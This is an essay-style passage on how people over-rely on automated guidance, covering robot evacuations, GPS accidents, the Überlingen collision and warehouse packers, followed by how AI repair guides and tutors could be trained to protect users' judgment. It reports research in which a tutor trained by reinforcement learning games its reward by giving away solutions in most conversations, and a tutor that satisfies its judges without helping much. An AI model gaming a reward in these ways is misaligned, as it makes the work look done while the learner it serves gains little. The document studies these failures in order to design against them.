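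The experiments may differ most from a good guide in how often the instructions are wrong. Where errors were planted, the AI was wrong in roughly 16 to 35% of cases, so participants who checked soon found errors. If one instruction in a hundred is wrong and a repair has 20 steps, the trainee will meet about one error in every five repairs, and most of those errors won't involve the label. She could compare the numbers on dozens of capacitors before she found a mismatch. By then she may be reading them out without really looking, as the warehouse pickers did with their codes.

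## Do people refuse when they should?

The trainee who fitted a 35 after reading what looked like a 45 noticed the problem, but carried on because checking would have cost her $20. People can fail to notice a wrong instruction, or notice it and fail to refuse. Suppose a guide gives 100 wrong instructions and she notices something odd about 60 of them. If she objects to half of those, she stops 30. She may notice more if the guide gives reasons she can check, but that won't help if she doesn't object.

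Besides time pressure, she may keep quiet out of deference, because a guide that has been right in ninety repairs may well have seen something she missed. She may also be afraid of being wrong alone. If the motor burns out after she overrules the guide, the mistake is hers, but if she fitted the part it named, the mistake is the guide's. Following the guide is therefore safer for her even when she thinks she is just as likely to be right.

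### Following a robot through smoke

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, had 26 people follow a robot through a building, and half of them saw it guide them badly. Minutes later, the researchers released artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot pointed towards an exit that the volunteers hadn't used, and all 26 followed the robot instead of leaving the way they had come in.

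CBS News reported that the researchers believed the volunteers saw the robot as an authority figure and were more willing to trust it under stress. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations they considered. The volunteers may have known there was no real fire, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to finish the experiment. Following the robot also wasn't obviously foolish, because a robot that is bad at finding a meeting room might still be able to find the fire exits.

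The team's smaller follow-up experiments are better evidence of over-reliance, because the robot's directions were plainly wrong. It sent some people towards a dark room blocked by furniture, and some of them still went. The team could stop people following the robot only by having it make mistakes during the emergency itself. If people respond to AI guides in the same way, a guide's error in last week's repair may not make them more careful today.

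Few studies have tried to repeat the result. CBS News reported that people were less likely to trust a faulty robot in simulations without an emergency, so urgency may matter. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), from the same line of research, says that the earlier work left many factors unexplored. It describes a virtual-reality version of the test, developed partly because a realistic physical evacuation is hard to stage. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) still cites overtrust, along with legal and ethical concerns, as a reason for robots to keep out of people's way in an evacuation, although it acknowledges that an active guide can help people who are disoriented. A test on 26 volunteers, who may have guessed that the fire was fake, is weak evidence for such a broad policy.

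### Drivers who followed the app

Navigation apps give wrong instructions outside the laboratory, sometimes with terrible results. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, wanted to study the resulting accidents, but none of the police departments and safety agencies they contacted had usable records. They turned to newspapers, as public health researchers sometimes do for rare events, and found 408 relevant English-language articles published from 2010 onwards. Removing opinion columns and duplicates left 158 separate incidents. Two researchers with degrees in both geography and computer science classified them.

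| Type of incident | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 90 | 57% |
| Stranded or stuck | 31 | 20% |
| Long detour | 25 | 16% |
| Driving on the wrong side of the road | 7 | 4% |
| Trespassing | 5 | 3% |

The incidents killed 52 people, but not all of them died because a driver obeyed a bad instruction. Distraction played a part in 21 of the fatal incidents, nearly half, including one in which a driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map.

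Where the coders could identify a technical cause, just over half the incidents involved missing or incorrect information about a road, such as its surface, width or the height of a bridge. A truck driver can often see a low bridge in time to refuse, but other mistakes are much harder to spot. One man was driving at night when his device told him to turn right at a place where a railway ran directly beside the slip road to a motorway. He turned onto the tracks, drove ten kilometres along them, and jumped out before a train destroyed the car.

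Of the incidents that news stories described in enough detail, 78% involved people away from their home area. One driver who went into a swamp explained that she didn't know the area, "so I just thought it was okay." She had no doubts, so making it easier for her to refuse would not have helped.

OECD's *Fatal GPS Misdirection in Rio's Favelas* (2025) describes an even clearer case, in which apps directed drivers into gang-controlled areas of Rio de Janeiro, where gunmen shot people. A visitor could hardly have recognised the danger from the road, so the apps were at fault rather than the drivers' reliance on them. Drivers in the Swiss town of Herisau had better grounds for refusing. SNSF's *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos* describes cars and delivery trucks getting stuck there on a steep gravel hiking trail closed to vehicles, because drivers follow the device and ignore the signs. The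 researchers favour giving drivers more responsibility, which makes sense in Herisau but would not have protected the visitors to Rio.

None of this shows how often drivers follow dangerous instructions. Newspapers are more likely to report a death than a long detour, and 97% of the articles that Lin and colleagues used came from five English-speaking countries. If a driver dies alone, nobody may learn that the device played a part. The researchers also had no count of the trips that went well, or of the lives that navigation devices have saved. The most important missing number for the question of refusal is how many drivers received a dangerous instruction and ignored it, because newspapers don't report those cases.

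### The collision over Überlingen

Refusing an instruction can also kill people. On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were converging at right angles at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Each had a collision-warning system called TCAS. The two systems coordinate so that one crew hears an order to climb and the other an order to descend.

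One controller in Zurich was responsible for both planes. His colleague was resting, maintenance work had disabled his main telephone lines and the visual collision alert on his radar, and he was also handling a delayed Airbus from a second workstation. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructs what happened next.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
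|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out, "It says climb" |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller doesn't hear them |
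| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster, and the copilot speaks up again |
| 0 | The planes collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The Boeing's crew had followed their warning, but the Tupolev's crew had followed the controller's instruction, which was the opposite of their own warning.

The controller's order came too late to keep the planes as far apart as the rules required. But if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. Descending became deadly because TCAS had also told the Boeing's crew to descend, which the controller didn't know. The Tupolev's crew would have had to work this out in about half a minute. Their flight manual was contradictory, giving air traffic control priority in avoiding collisions but also prohibiting any manoeuvre against a TCAS order.

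The copilot had noticed the conflict. He was an experienced pilot, but an instructor had joined the flight to supervise the commander, so the copilot sat behind them with no assigned duties. When he pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, the instructor, who was in charge, replied, "He is guiding us down." The copilot asked, "Descend?" and then the controller came back on the radio.

Nobody had acknowledged the controller's first order, probably because the crew were still discussing it. He repeated it more emphatically, though he had no new grounds for it. That ended the discussion, and BFU thinks the two pilots took the repetition as further confirmation that they should descend. The controller then told them the other plane was ahead to the right, when it was to the left. BFU concluded that the copilot's comments were "not assertive enough to demand full consideration" from the instructor.

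The commander had spotted the Boeing almost a minute before the collision, but at night, with the planes approaching each other at about 1,300 kilometres an hour, neither crew could judge the other plane's height by eye until the last few seconds.

A near miss over Japan in 2001 had exposed the same problem. The crew of a Boeing 747 with clearance to descend ignored a TCAS order to climb, while the crew of a DC-10 obeyed its order to descend. The planes came within 10 metres of each other, FlightGlobal reported, and avoided a collision only because the pilots could see each other and manoeuvred violently.

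In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, changed its procedures to require crews to follow a TCAS order immediately, even if a controller tells them to do something else (Flight Safety Foundation, 2004). EUROCONTROL (2007), the European air traffic organisation, describes a case where this worked. A controller told the crew of a Boeing 737 to climb, but they followed TCAS and descended while the other plane, an Airbus, climbed. The planes passed more than 1,000 feet apart.

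Pilots have not reliably obeyed the rule. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* used radar data from nine million flight hours and classed only 38% of TCAS orders as followed. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international controllers' federation IFATCA, adds that pilots flew the opposite way in 34% of cases. Some of the others may only have been slow, since responses were much better twelve seconds after the order. FlightGlobal noted that the analysis also can't directly show how much the lapses reduced safety. But the lapses continued long after the rule became clear, so writing down who has priority doesn't guarantee that people will act on it. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* promotes functions that help the autopilot carry out the manoeuvre.

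A person should obey a system's order immediately when they have no time to check it, they have no better information than the system, and hesitating is more dangerous than responding to an occasional false alarm. At Überlingen, another crew's safety was a further reason to obey. None of these conditions applies when someone is choosing a capacitor.

### Packers who chose a bigger box

People sometimes depart from instructions in ordinary work, where they have time to think and the stakes are low. In Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm tells packers which items to put in which box, and in what order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages.

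On average, the departures made packing slower. Sun and colleagues attribute them to two causes. Sometimes the packers knew something the algorithm didn't and had a better solution. At other times the instruction was sound, but the packer couldn't carry it out exactly or didn't want to. A supervisor who saw only that someone had taken a larger box couldn't tell which had happened. Packers packed 5.8% of packages differently from the instructions, but that figure doesn't measure how many instructions were wrong.

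The researchers then built an algorithm that predicted when packers would switch to a larger box and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm. For the packages the new algorithm targeted, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

The company gained time by treating refusals as evidence about its instructions instead of telling the packers to try harder. The gain was modest, and packers still switched boxes for nearly a quarter of the targeted packages. The method also carries a risk for a repair guide, because software that learns to predict what people do will learn their bad habits along with their good reasons. If technicians often skipped the second voltage test, the guide might drop it. To avoid that, the company would have to find out why people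 departed from an instruction before changing it.

### Making it easier to object

Airlines have tried for decades to get junior crew members to speak up. Many teach a graded challenge, in which a copilot starts with a question and becomes more direct if the captain doesn't respond. One version is called PACE, for probe, alert, challenge and emergency. The copilot asks about the problem, states the danger, challenges the captain's decision, and finally takes action. Because the steps are fixed, a nervous copilot knows what to say next, and the captain knows that a second remark is more serious than the first.

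The copilot at Überlingen never got beyond the milder steps. Only the commander and the instructor had received training in crew cooperation, and the instructor was qualified to teach it. The accident shows that teaching senior people isn't enough, though one accident can't show that such training fails. In 2001 the psychologist Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of crew training and found that it generally improved attitudes, learning and behaviour, but they couldn't establish whether it made flying safer.

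A person working with an AI guide shouldn't have to escalate through those steps. A junior pilot has to become more assertive because the captain may be busy or proud, but designers can make the guide respond as fully to the mildest objection, such as "Descend?", as it would to "We must climb."

Pilots also repeat a controller's instructions to show that they heard correctly, and hospital staff do the same when laboratories phone in urgent results. In a 2004 study of 822 such calls, Joan Barenfanger and colleagues found errors in 3.5% when they asked the person receiving the result to repeat it. That is good evidence that reading back catches mishearing, but it won't catch an instruction that was wrong to begin with. The Tupolev's instructor correctly read back the order to descend. Similarly, a homeowner who repeats "fit the 35" shows only that she heard the guide. She can test the instruction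 itself by reading out the number on the old part.

Some employers in dangerous industries give every worker the authority to stop a job that seems unsafe. This goes further than the law, which protects refusal mainly in cases of serious danger. But the authority means little if workers have strong reasons not to use it. A 2018 paper on the subject by Weber, MacGregor and colleagues takes its title from a complaint: "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done." There is little direct evidence that such policies prevent accidents, partly because nobody can observe what would have happened if work had continued.

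When an AI guides a technician, stop-work authority requires a stop command that always works, a safe place to stop, and an employer who pays for the time spent stopped. If the company records stops, it should link them to the instruction that prompted them, not to the technician's performance score, or technicians will soon learn not to stop.

### When the person hesitates

The trainee is removing an old capacitor, and the guide tells her to pull off the brown wire. Her hand stops. The guide waits a moment and asks, "What do you see?" She says there are two brown wires. The second runs behind the capacitor, out of the camera's view.

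She hadn't refused, or even decided that the guide was wrong. A guide that recognised only a spoken "no" would have repeated the instruction, and she might have pulled the nearer wire. A pause, a second look at a label or a questioning tone can mean that the guide has missed something. Suppose one pause in ten points to a real problem, a short question uncovers half of those problems, and each would otherwise have wasted ten minutes. Asking then saves 30 seconds on average and takes about five. But pauses are common, and asking about all of them would be unbearable, so the guide should ask only at steps where a mistake matters.

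"What do you see?" is a better question than "Are you sure?", which requires her to defend herself and may lead her to give in. The first question works for wires and numbers because she can see them clearly. It would have been a poor question for the Tupolev's crew, who could see the Boeing's lights but couldn't judge its height.

If she still doesn't act, the guide should never repeat the order more forcefully without new grounds, because a firmer voice makes an instruction sound better supported even though the evidence hasn't changed. It can repeat the same words if she may not have heard. Otherwise it needs something new, such as a meter reading, a clearer view of the wire or a diagram from the manufacturer. If it has nothing new, it should say so and help her stop safely.

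In an emergency, such as when she reached towards the charged capacitor, the guide should give the order first and explain it once her hands are clear. The explanation lets her judge whether the alarm was justified. If the guide raised too many false alarms, she would start ignoring them. Where possible, the guide should also tell her to stop rather than to do something quickly, because an unnecessary stop usually wastes a few seconds, while a hasty movement inside a machine can do serious damage.

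She and the guide should agree on the rules before the work starts, while she has time to question them. When the guide says "stop", she should stop before arguing. If it says the power is off but her meter shows a voltage, she should trust the meter and keep her hands out.

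## How a guide could be trained to protect judgment

Developers train the model behind a guide, partly through reinforcement learning, because nobody can write out in advance what it should say each time a trainee hesitates over a wire. The model tries many responses, a scoring rule gives each result a number called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model to produce high-scoring behaviour more often. How the guide treats people therefore depends largely on what the reward measures.

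The easiest way to score a guide is to count finished jobs. Suppose a trainee is replacing a capacitor. One guide tells her, "Fit the 45." Another has her read the number on the old capacitor and find its match, which takes ten seconds longer. Both repairs work, but a reward for completed repairs with a small deduction for time favours the first guide, even if the trainee never learns to choose a capacitor herself.

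Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, saw something similar when they trained a small language model to tutor maths. They trained it on conversations with a student simulated by another language model, and after each conversation the student tried the same problem again. When the reward counted only the student's success, the trained tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations, up from 29.3% before training. The student's success rate rose by 36 percentage points, but in most cases the student had just read the answer.

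Rewarding an AI for users' approval also has problems, because the people who like an AI most may be the worst at catching its mistakes, as in the experiment with the meals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, warns that systems optimised for short-term satisfaction may weaken people's long-term ability to act for themselves. It adds that users may get used to the system gradually and not notice the harm until they depend on it.

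### A reward with two parts

A developer who cares about both the repair and the person can combine them in a weighted sum:

reward = (1 − λ) × *A* + λ × *U*

Here *A* is a person's performance with the guide, *U* is the same person's later performance without it, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much *U* counts.

Suppose trainees with a terse guide get 95% of repairs right, but only 40% when they work alone a month later. With a guide that teaches, they get 90% right at first and 70% alone. The terse guide scores higher if λ is 0, but the teaching guide overtakes it once λ exceeds about 0.14. The homeowner might reasonably want λ close to 0 and the trainee might want 0.5, so a guide trained with one value for everybody would serve at least one of them badly. The guide could instead set λ by asking each person whether they want to learn.

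For the reward to protect judgment as well as skill, the later test has to include some wrong instructions.

*U* is slow and expensive to measure. The company knows whether a repair worked as soon as the cold air comes on. To find out what the trainee learned, it has to wait, take the guide away, and pay someone to supervise her. It then gets a single result that reflects hundreds of earlier instructions, without knowing which ones helped. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) reports an experiment that compared forms of maths practice among more than 6,000 middle-school students, with a test only one week later.

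Reinforcement learning needs even more feedback than that. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had 10,000 training problems and simulated eight conversations for each one they used, so one pass through all the problems would take 80,000 conversations. No company could follow each conversation with a supervised test of a real person. Researchers therefore look for an earlier measurement that predicts what people will learn.

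### Proximal State Nudging

In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) propose using the difference that help makes at each moment. They developed the method for shared control, in which a person and a computer steer a vehicle together. In the usual arrangement, called blending, an expert program supplies a fixed share of the control, α, and the person supplies the rest. If α is 0.8, the car mostly does what the expert program would do, so a learner may take a corner well and wrongly believe that their own steering did it.

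The method first estimates how much help matters in each state, meaning each combination of position, direction and speed. The researchers collect drives with and without assistance, compare the results drivers can expect from each state, and scale the difference to a number between 0 and 1, called φ. This number is low where a student would do well without help or badly even with it. The idea comes from Vygotsky's zone of proximal development.

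Next, the software compares several paths the car could take. Each path's score is

*J* = *w*₁ × average φ along the path + *w*₂ × task reward,

and both weights were 0.5 in the experiments. Suppose the ideal racing line has an average φ of 0.2 and a task reward of 0.9, while a slightly wider line has 0.7 for each. The ideal line scores 0.55 and the wider one 0.7, so the software steers towards the wider line, where the driver has more to learn. It takes only the first action on that path before planning again.

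Finally, the software reduces its share of the control where φ is high:

α′ = α × (1 − φ)

With α = 0.8 and φ = 0.75, assistance falls to 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, and the driver supplies the other 80%. Srivastava and colleagues withdraw help where it makes the most difference, arguing that people can learn from a result only if they can tell that their own actions caused it.

This is plausible, but φ measures how much help improves performance, not how much anyone learns. When software does most of the steering, a beginner may get through a corner far beyond their ability. φ would be large in that case, although the beginner might learn very little from attempting the corner alone.

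The team tested the method in two driving simulator studies, each with 30 people in three equal groups. One group practised with ordinary blending, one with Proximal State Nudging and one alone. Everybody drove unassisted before and after practice.

In the racing study, people practised for two laps of a two-mile track. Lap times improved about five times as much with Proximal State Nudging as with blending. People who had practised alone improved their lap times even more, and by a statistically significant margin. But compared with them, the Proximal State Nudging group became smoother drivers, moved closer to an expert's line, and had less than half as many collisions during practice. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that people practising alone may have concentrated on speed and neglected everything else.

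In the parking study, people made four practice attempts at parallel parking. The Proximal State Nudging group improved more than both other groups in time and collisions, but the statistically strong results came mainly from a test with an unfamiliar starting angle. On that test, the group improved more than seven times as much as the blending group. Such a ratio can make a small difference look large, since an improvement of three and a half seconds is seven times an improvement of half a second. The nudging group also had fewer than 60% as many practice collisions as people who practised alone, though blending was safer still.

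Doing better from a new angle is encouraging, because it suggests that people learned more than one fixed sequence of movements. But each group had only ten people, most of them university students, who practised and took the test in a single session. Although the researchers emphasized skill atrophy, they studied beginners acquiring a skill, not experienced drivers losing one. They also estimated φ beforehand from other novices' driving and kept it fixed, so the estimate didn't change as each student improved. The studies included no deliberately wrong assistance, so they provide no evidence about judgment.

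Proximal State Nudging blends steering inputs rather than giving spoken instructions. A voice guide can't give 20% of an instruction like "pull off the brown wire", but it can reduce its help in stages, from a full instruction to a hint, then a question, then silence. A repair company could estimate φ for each step by comparing trainees who had the guide with trainees who didn't. If nearly all of them pull out the disconnect correctly with or without the guide, they have little to learn from doing that step unaided. If 95% choose the right capacitor with the guide and 60% without, the guide should let the trainee try before it speaks.

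The same calculation would reduce help with discharging the capacitor, where the gap may also be large. A spoken guide would therefore need a separate rule to keep full help on dangerous steps, regardless of φ.

In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Bragg and Brunskill (2020) describe an earlier method, Stochastic Q-Bumpers, designed to give people strong support while still letting them learn. The algorithm estimates how much worse the learner's action is than an expert's. If the difference passes a threshold, the algorithm may replace the action, and it becomes more likely to do so as the difference grows. Learners can therefore make small mistakes and see what happens, while the algorithm usually prevents large ones. Bragg and Brunskill report much better learning with high levels of support in several tasks, including a complex flight control task. But the method assumes that the student learns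 in the same way as a particular kind of software. Srivastava and colleagues compared it with their own method on simulated students playing Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft-landing game. Students trained with Srivastava and colleagues' method landed better unassisted and about as well with assistance.

### Learning which kind of help to show

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used the weighted sum directly, with real people. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as a cook who wanted to become more flexible. For each question, the software could show nothing, an explanation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button for requesting the recommendation and explanation.

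The researchers first gave 142 people a mix of these kinds of help and recorded how well they did at the time and on later questions without help. An algorithm then identified which help had led to the best results in each of 64 situations, defined by factors such as the person's earlier answers and their need for cognition. The researchers trained one version of the software only for immediate accuracy (λ = 0) and another only for learning (λ = 1).

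In experiments with 316 and 964 new participants, the version trained for accuracy reliably produced more accurate decisions than a version that always showed a recommendation and an explanation. Training for learning was much less successful. It produced more learning than training for accuracy only among people with a low need for cognition in the first experiment, and it did not significantly outperform always showing both in either experiment. A version with λ = 0.5 matched the versions trained for a single goal on both accuracy and learning, but by then the groups hardly differed in how much they had learned.

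Even the success with accuracy is hard to carry over to a repair guide, because the software had information on whether the AI's recommendation was right and often showed nothing when it was wrong. The researchers acknowledge that this was unrealistic. A guide that has misread a label has no such signal to withhold its advice.

In the larger experiment, among people with a low need for cognition, those who saw only explanations learned more than those who always saw recommendations too, but they also relied more on the AI when it was wrong. A developer who rewarded learning alone could therefore train a guide that leaves people knowing more about air conditioners but easier to mislead. The developer also could not have measured learning by asking people how much they had learned, because their impressions did not correlate with their test results.

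The researchers also noticed that people with a low need for cognition pressed the help button only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. A guide that waits for questions may therefore give some people little help.

### Leaving the decision points to the person

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, tried to avoid measuring people's later performance by training programming assistants to increase "empowerment". This is a mathematical measure of how much a person's next action influences what happens afterwards. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, had used a similar aim to help people control a simulated vehicle without guessing their goal.

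The method relies on a simple inequality. The information that a person's next action gives about the future can't exceed the uncertainty about that action:

*I*(next action; future | work so far) ≤ *H*(next action | work so far)

When a programmer's next bit of code is easy to predict, typing it herself gives her little influence over how the program turns out. The assistant should type that part for her and stop when she has a real choice to make.

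Ellis and colleagues cut existing programs off at random points and used a language model to estimate how predictable the following text was. They then trained the assistant to produce the longest continuation whose overall probability stayed above a threshold. This required no user ratings. In tests, a simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192% higher with these assistants than with assistants trained by a standard method, so it solved nearly three times as many problems.

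Eighteen real programmers then compared one of these assistants with an untrained one that made suggestions of limited length, and 78% said they would enjoy the trained assistant more. It made fewer suggestions per person (about 208, compared with 333), but the programmers accepted a larger share of them (8.1%, compared with 6.2%) and deleted less of what they had accepted. The study didn't report whether anyone programmed better without help afterwards, so "empowered" here means having more influence over the current work.

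A repair guide trained like this might say "Take out the four screws and lift off the panel" as a single instruction, then pause when the homeowner could sensibly either continue or call a technician. That would be better than asking permission for every screw. But a predictable step can still be the one most worth checking. If everyone expects the next step to be fitting a new capacitor, the guide would not pause there, even if it had confidently misread the label. Predictable steps may also be what a beginner needs to practise.

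### Rewarding a tutor for how it teaches

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues added a penalty to discourage the tutor from giving away answers. Other language models read each conversation and judged whether the tutor had revealed the solution and whether its help was constructive. If any judge rejected the conversation, the tutor's reward, which was otherwise based on the student's success, dropped by a fixed amount.

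| Tutor | Rise in student's success rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained with a penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| Trained with a penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

The smaller penalty removed most of the giveaways, but performance fell by about five points. This is good evidence that developers can turn a written teaching principle into a reward that changes a model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about learning, because the simulated student retried the problem it had just discussed and could still see the conversation. A new problem would have been harder to solve by copying, as a different model of air conditioner would be for the trainee.

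### When to speak

A reminder can be useless if it comes fifteen seconds late. *PrISM-Observer* (Arakawa, Yakura and Goel, 2024) describes a smartwatch assistant that works out when to interrupt. It uses sound and wrist movement to estimate which step a person has reached, and records of earlier sessions to predict when they will reach an important one. Once the prediction is certain enough, it starts a countdown. For some steps, it gives a reminder about 15 seconds before the expected moment. For others, it waits until about 15 seconds afterwards and asks "Have you done it?" only if it hasn't detected the step.

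Sensor data made the predictions more accurate, especially for tasks that people can do in different orders. The average timing error fell from 119.5 to 61.5 seconds for cooking and from 50.1 to 22.3 seconds for making a latte. For wound care, which has a fixed order, it fell only from 26.8 to 24.1 seconds. The predictions improved even though the watch recognised individual steps only about half the time.

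Ten people then cooked an egg and a sausage while wearing the watch, and most skipped a step or two on purpose. The assistant correctly decided whether to mention a forgotten step in 22 of 25 cases. One person wasn't bothered by a false alarm, while another was disappointed when the watch missed a skipped step. A third got a reminder to wipe the pan when the sausage was already in it.

The waiting version suits the trainee better when a mistake is easy to fix, because she gets a chance to remember the step herself. But a reminder to photograph the wires should come before she pulls them off, because it would be no use afterward. Arakawa and colleagues also suggest switching from advance reminders to waiting as a person gets used to a task, which would be a simple form of fading, though they have not tested this.

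The guide must also decide whether a mistake is worth mentioning. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested a computer copilot in Lunar Lander that takes over only when its own action would be better than the player's for every possible landing site, so it doesn't have to guess where the player wants to go. Eight people landed successfully in 14% of attempts when flying alone, 68% with a copilot that constantly adjusted their controls, and 92% with the selective one. They felt they had about as much influence over the spacecraft with the selective copilot as they did alone. The researchers didn't test whether anyone had become a better pilot.

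The rule applies quite well to the repair. The guide should stop the homeowner from putting her hand beside a charged capacitor, because that is a bad idea whether she wants a quick repair, a cheap one or just six more weeks of cold air. The guide shouldn't push her towards carrying on or calling a technician, because that choice depends on what she wants. But the rule would also let the guide interrupt her for holding a screwdriver slightly inefficiently. Adding Bragg and Brunskill's threshold would limit interruptions to mistakes that are clearly harmful as well as wrong for every goal.

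The guide may still be wrong. When it misreads the old label as 35, it will judge her correct 45 to be wrong, whatever she wants. So unless she is in immediate danger, it should interrupt with something she can check. *Human-AI collaboration in physical tasks* (Arakawa, 2025) describes a related approach in the watch's question-answering system, which states its assumption before it answers: "If you are washing your hands, then the next step is cutting vegetables." A person doing something else can tell at once that the advice doesn't apply.

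### From written rules to training examples

Developers publish rules instructing a model to support people's choices, but the model also needs to learn how to do that while guiding someone through a task such as an air conditioner repair. One way to teach it is with pairs of replies to the same situation, one preferred and one rejected. The training software adjusts the model to make the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely.

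| Situation | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| The trainee is choosing a new capacitor. The guide reads the old label as 35, but the true value is 45. | "Wipe the label and read me the number before the µF. The new one has to match." | "Fit the 35. It's the right part for this unit." |
| She reaches towards a capacitor that may still be charged. | "Stop. Hands out. Measure it." | "Before you go on, what could still hurt you here?" |
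| The homeowner, who just wants the job done, is ready to open the panel. | "Take out the four screws." | "Why do you think we open the panel first?" |
| She says the power is off, so she'll skip the discharge tool. | "It can hold a charge with the power off. Use the tool, or close the panel and stop here." | "That's up to you. Now pull off the wires." |

The capacitor example alone could teach the model that questions are always better than instructions. The next two examples correct that, and the last teaches it that respecting a refusal doesn't mean helping someone do something dangerous. Developers should also include versions of the first situation with a clean label that the guide reads confidently, and keep the same preferred reply. Otherwise the model may learn to ask for a check only when it already has doubts.

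The people who choose between replies need to know the facts that the guide missed. If they aren't told that the label says 45, "Fit the 35" may look like the clearer answer. They should also hear the replies spoken at the pace of the work, since a sentence that looks helpful on a screen can feel too long to someone holding a panel in place.

Developers can also use similar rules to score a model. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) includes tests in which a user, typically a student, asks for guidance on a question without being given the answer. A model scores well if it gives useful help and leaves the answer to the user. Developers could reward a guide in the same way, but the users in these tests say what they want, and a real trainee may not mention that she wants to learn.

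A guide trained on pairs and scores learns to behave as their writers think it should. The writers may be wrong about what protects judgment, so a company would still need to compare how people do later, after using guides trained on different examples.

### How the training could go wrong

A guide trained to involve people may learn to pester them with questions if the reward counts each question as a sign of respect. Developers can lower the reward according to how much time each question takes. They can also run a simulated conversation twice from the same question, answering "yes" once and "no" once, and give the question no credit if the next instruction is the same. They would have to exempt questions meant to help someone remember a procedure, such as "What comes first?", because the right next step doesn't depend on the answer.

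Training can also produce a guide that withholds help. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues removed the student's success from the reward, leaving only the judges' verdict, the tutor gave away the solution in just 3.4% of conversations. But the student's success rate rose by only 7.6 points, less than with the untrained tutor. The comparison isn't quite fair, because some of the untrained tutor's advantage came from revealing answers. Still, a tutor can satisfy its judges without helping the student much. A company that rewarded its guide when trainees asked fewer questions would run a similar risk, since the guide could discourage questions by being unpleasant.

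The hardest problem is that developers will do much of this training on simulated people. Simulation is attractive because experiments with real students are slow and expensive, as MacLellan, Stowers and Brady (2024) explain. They found that, for a fractions tutor, models tuned to individual students predicted behaviour better than generic ones. *PEARL* (2026), a method for training tutors that teach through questions, uses simulated students with adjustable knowledge, habits of thought and ability to learn.

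These improve on a student that simply rereads the conversation, but a simulated trainee will learn to trust a reliable guide too much only if somebody builds in that tendency. The results for Proximal State Nudging are a reason for caution about relying on simulation. In Lunar Lander, simulated students who used it learned more than those who practised alone, but in the racing study, real people improved their lap times more by practising alone. The tasks were different, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but a developer who had tested only in simulation would have expected practice alone to come last.

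Buçinca and colleagues chose to learn from real people for this reason. They point out that experiments have generally contradicted researchers' earlier assumption that explanations would help people decide when to rely on an AI. A simulation built on that assumption would have rewarded a guide for explaining everything.

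## How to test whether a guide protects judgment

A company that has trained its guide on better examples still has to find out whether using it leaves people better off. Most studies of live guidance end too early to show this, because they measure how well people do a task only while the guide is running.

In Generative Tutorial, a careful study from September 2026, Wu and colleagues had people make a strawberry matcha latte and red-bean mochi, set a dinner table and arrange a bouquet. Participants used generated pictures and videos for two tasks, and clips and stills from YouTube tutorials for the other two. Raters marked each step against a checklist without knowing which guidance the person had used. Scores averaged 92.8 out of 100 with generated guidance and 86.6 with the tutorials.

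After each task, people rated how well they could do it again without guidance. The ratings averaged 5.54 out of 7 for generated guidance and 5.40 for the tutorials, which is not a clear difference. Wu and colleagues didn't check whether the ratings were accurate. They were interested in immediate help rather than learning, and they acknowledge that they didn't test what people remembered or could apply elsewhere.

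The study also came close to testing judgment by accident. People reported guidance that seemed wrong, impossible or mismatched in 26 of the 48 tasks with generated guidance and 21 of the 48 with tutorials. One generated video showed five balls of dough when the instructions called for four. But the researchers learned about such errors mainly from people who noticed them, and someone who made five balls without noticing the mistake would not have reported it.

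Some studies do test people alone afterwards, as Bellos and colleagues did with their tea and quesadilla tasks. The logic-puzzle experiment, by a different Wu and colleagues, shows why this extra test is useful. Practice scores overestimated by about 6% how well people who had used help would later do alone. This small error made help look better than it was.

### Marking an AI's replies

Leaving people out and marking what the AI writes is much cheaper. *HumanAgencyBench*, from September 2025, does this for six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, respecting a user's unusual values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and declining to act as a partner or personal adviser. GPT-4.1 wrote 500 messages from imaginary users for each behaviour. Another OpenAI model, o3, marked the replies out of ten, deducting points for listed faults.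 In the learning tests, a reply loses seven points for giving away the answer and four for failing to ask guiding questions.

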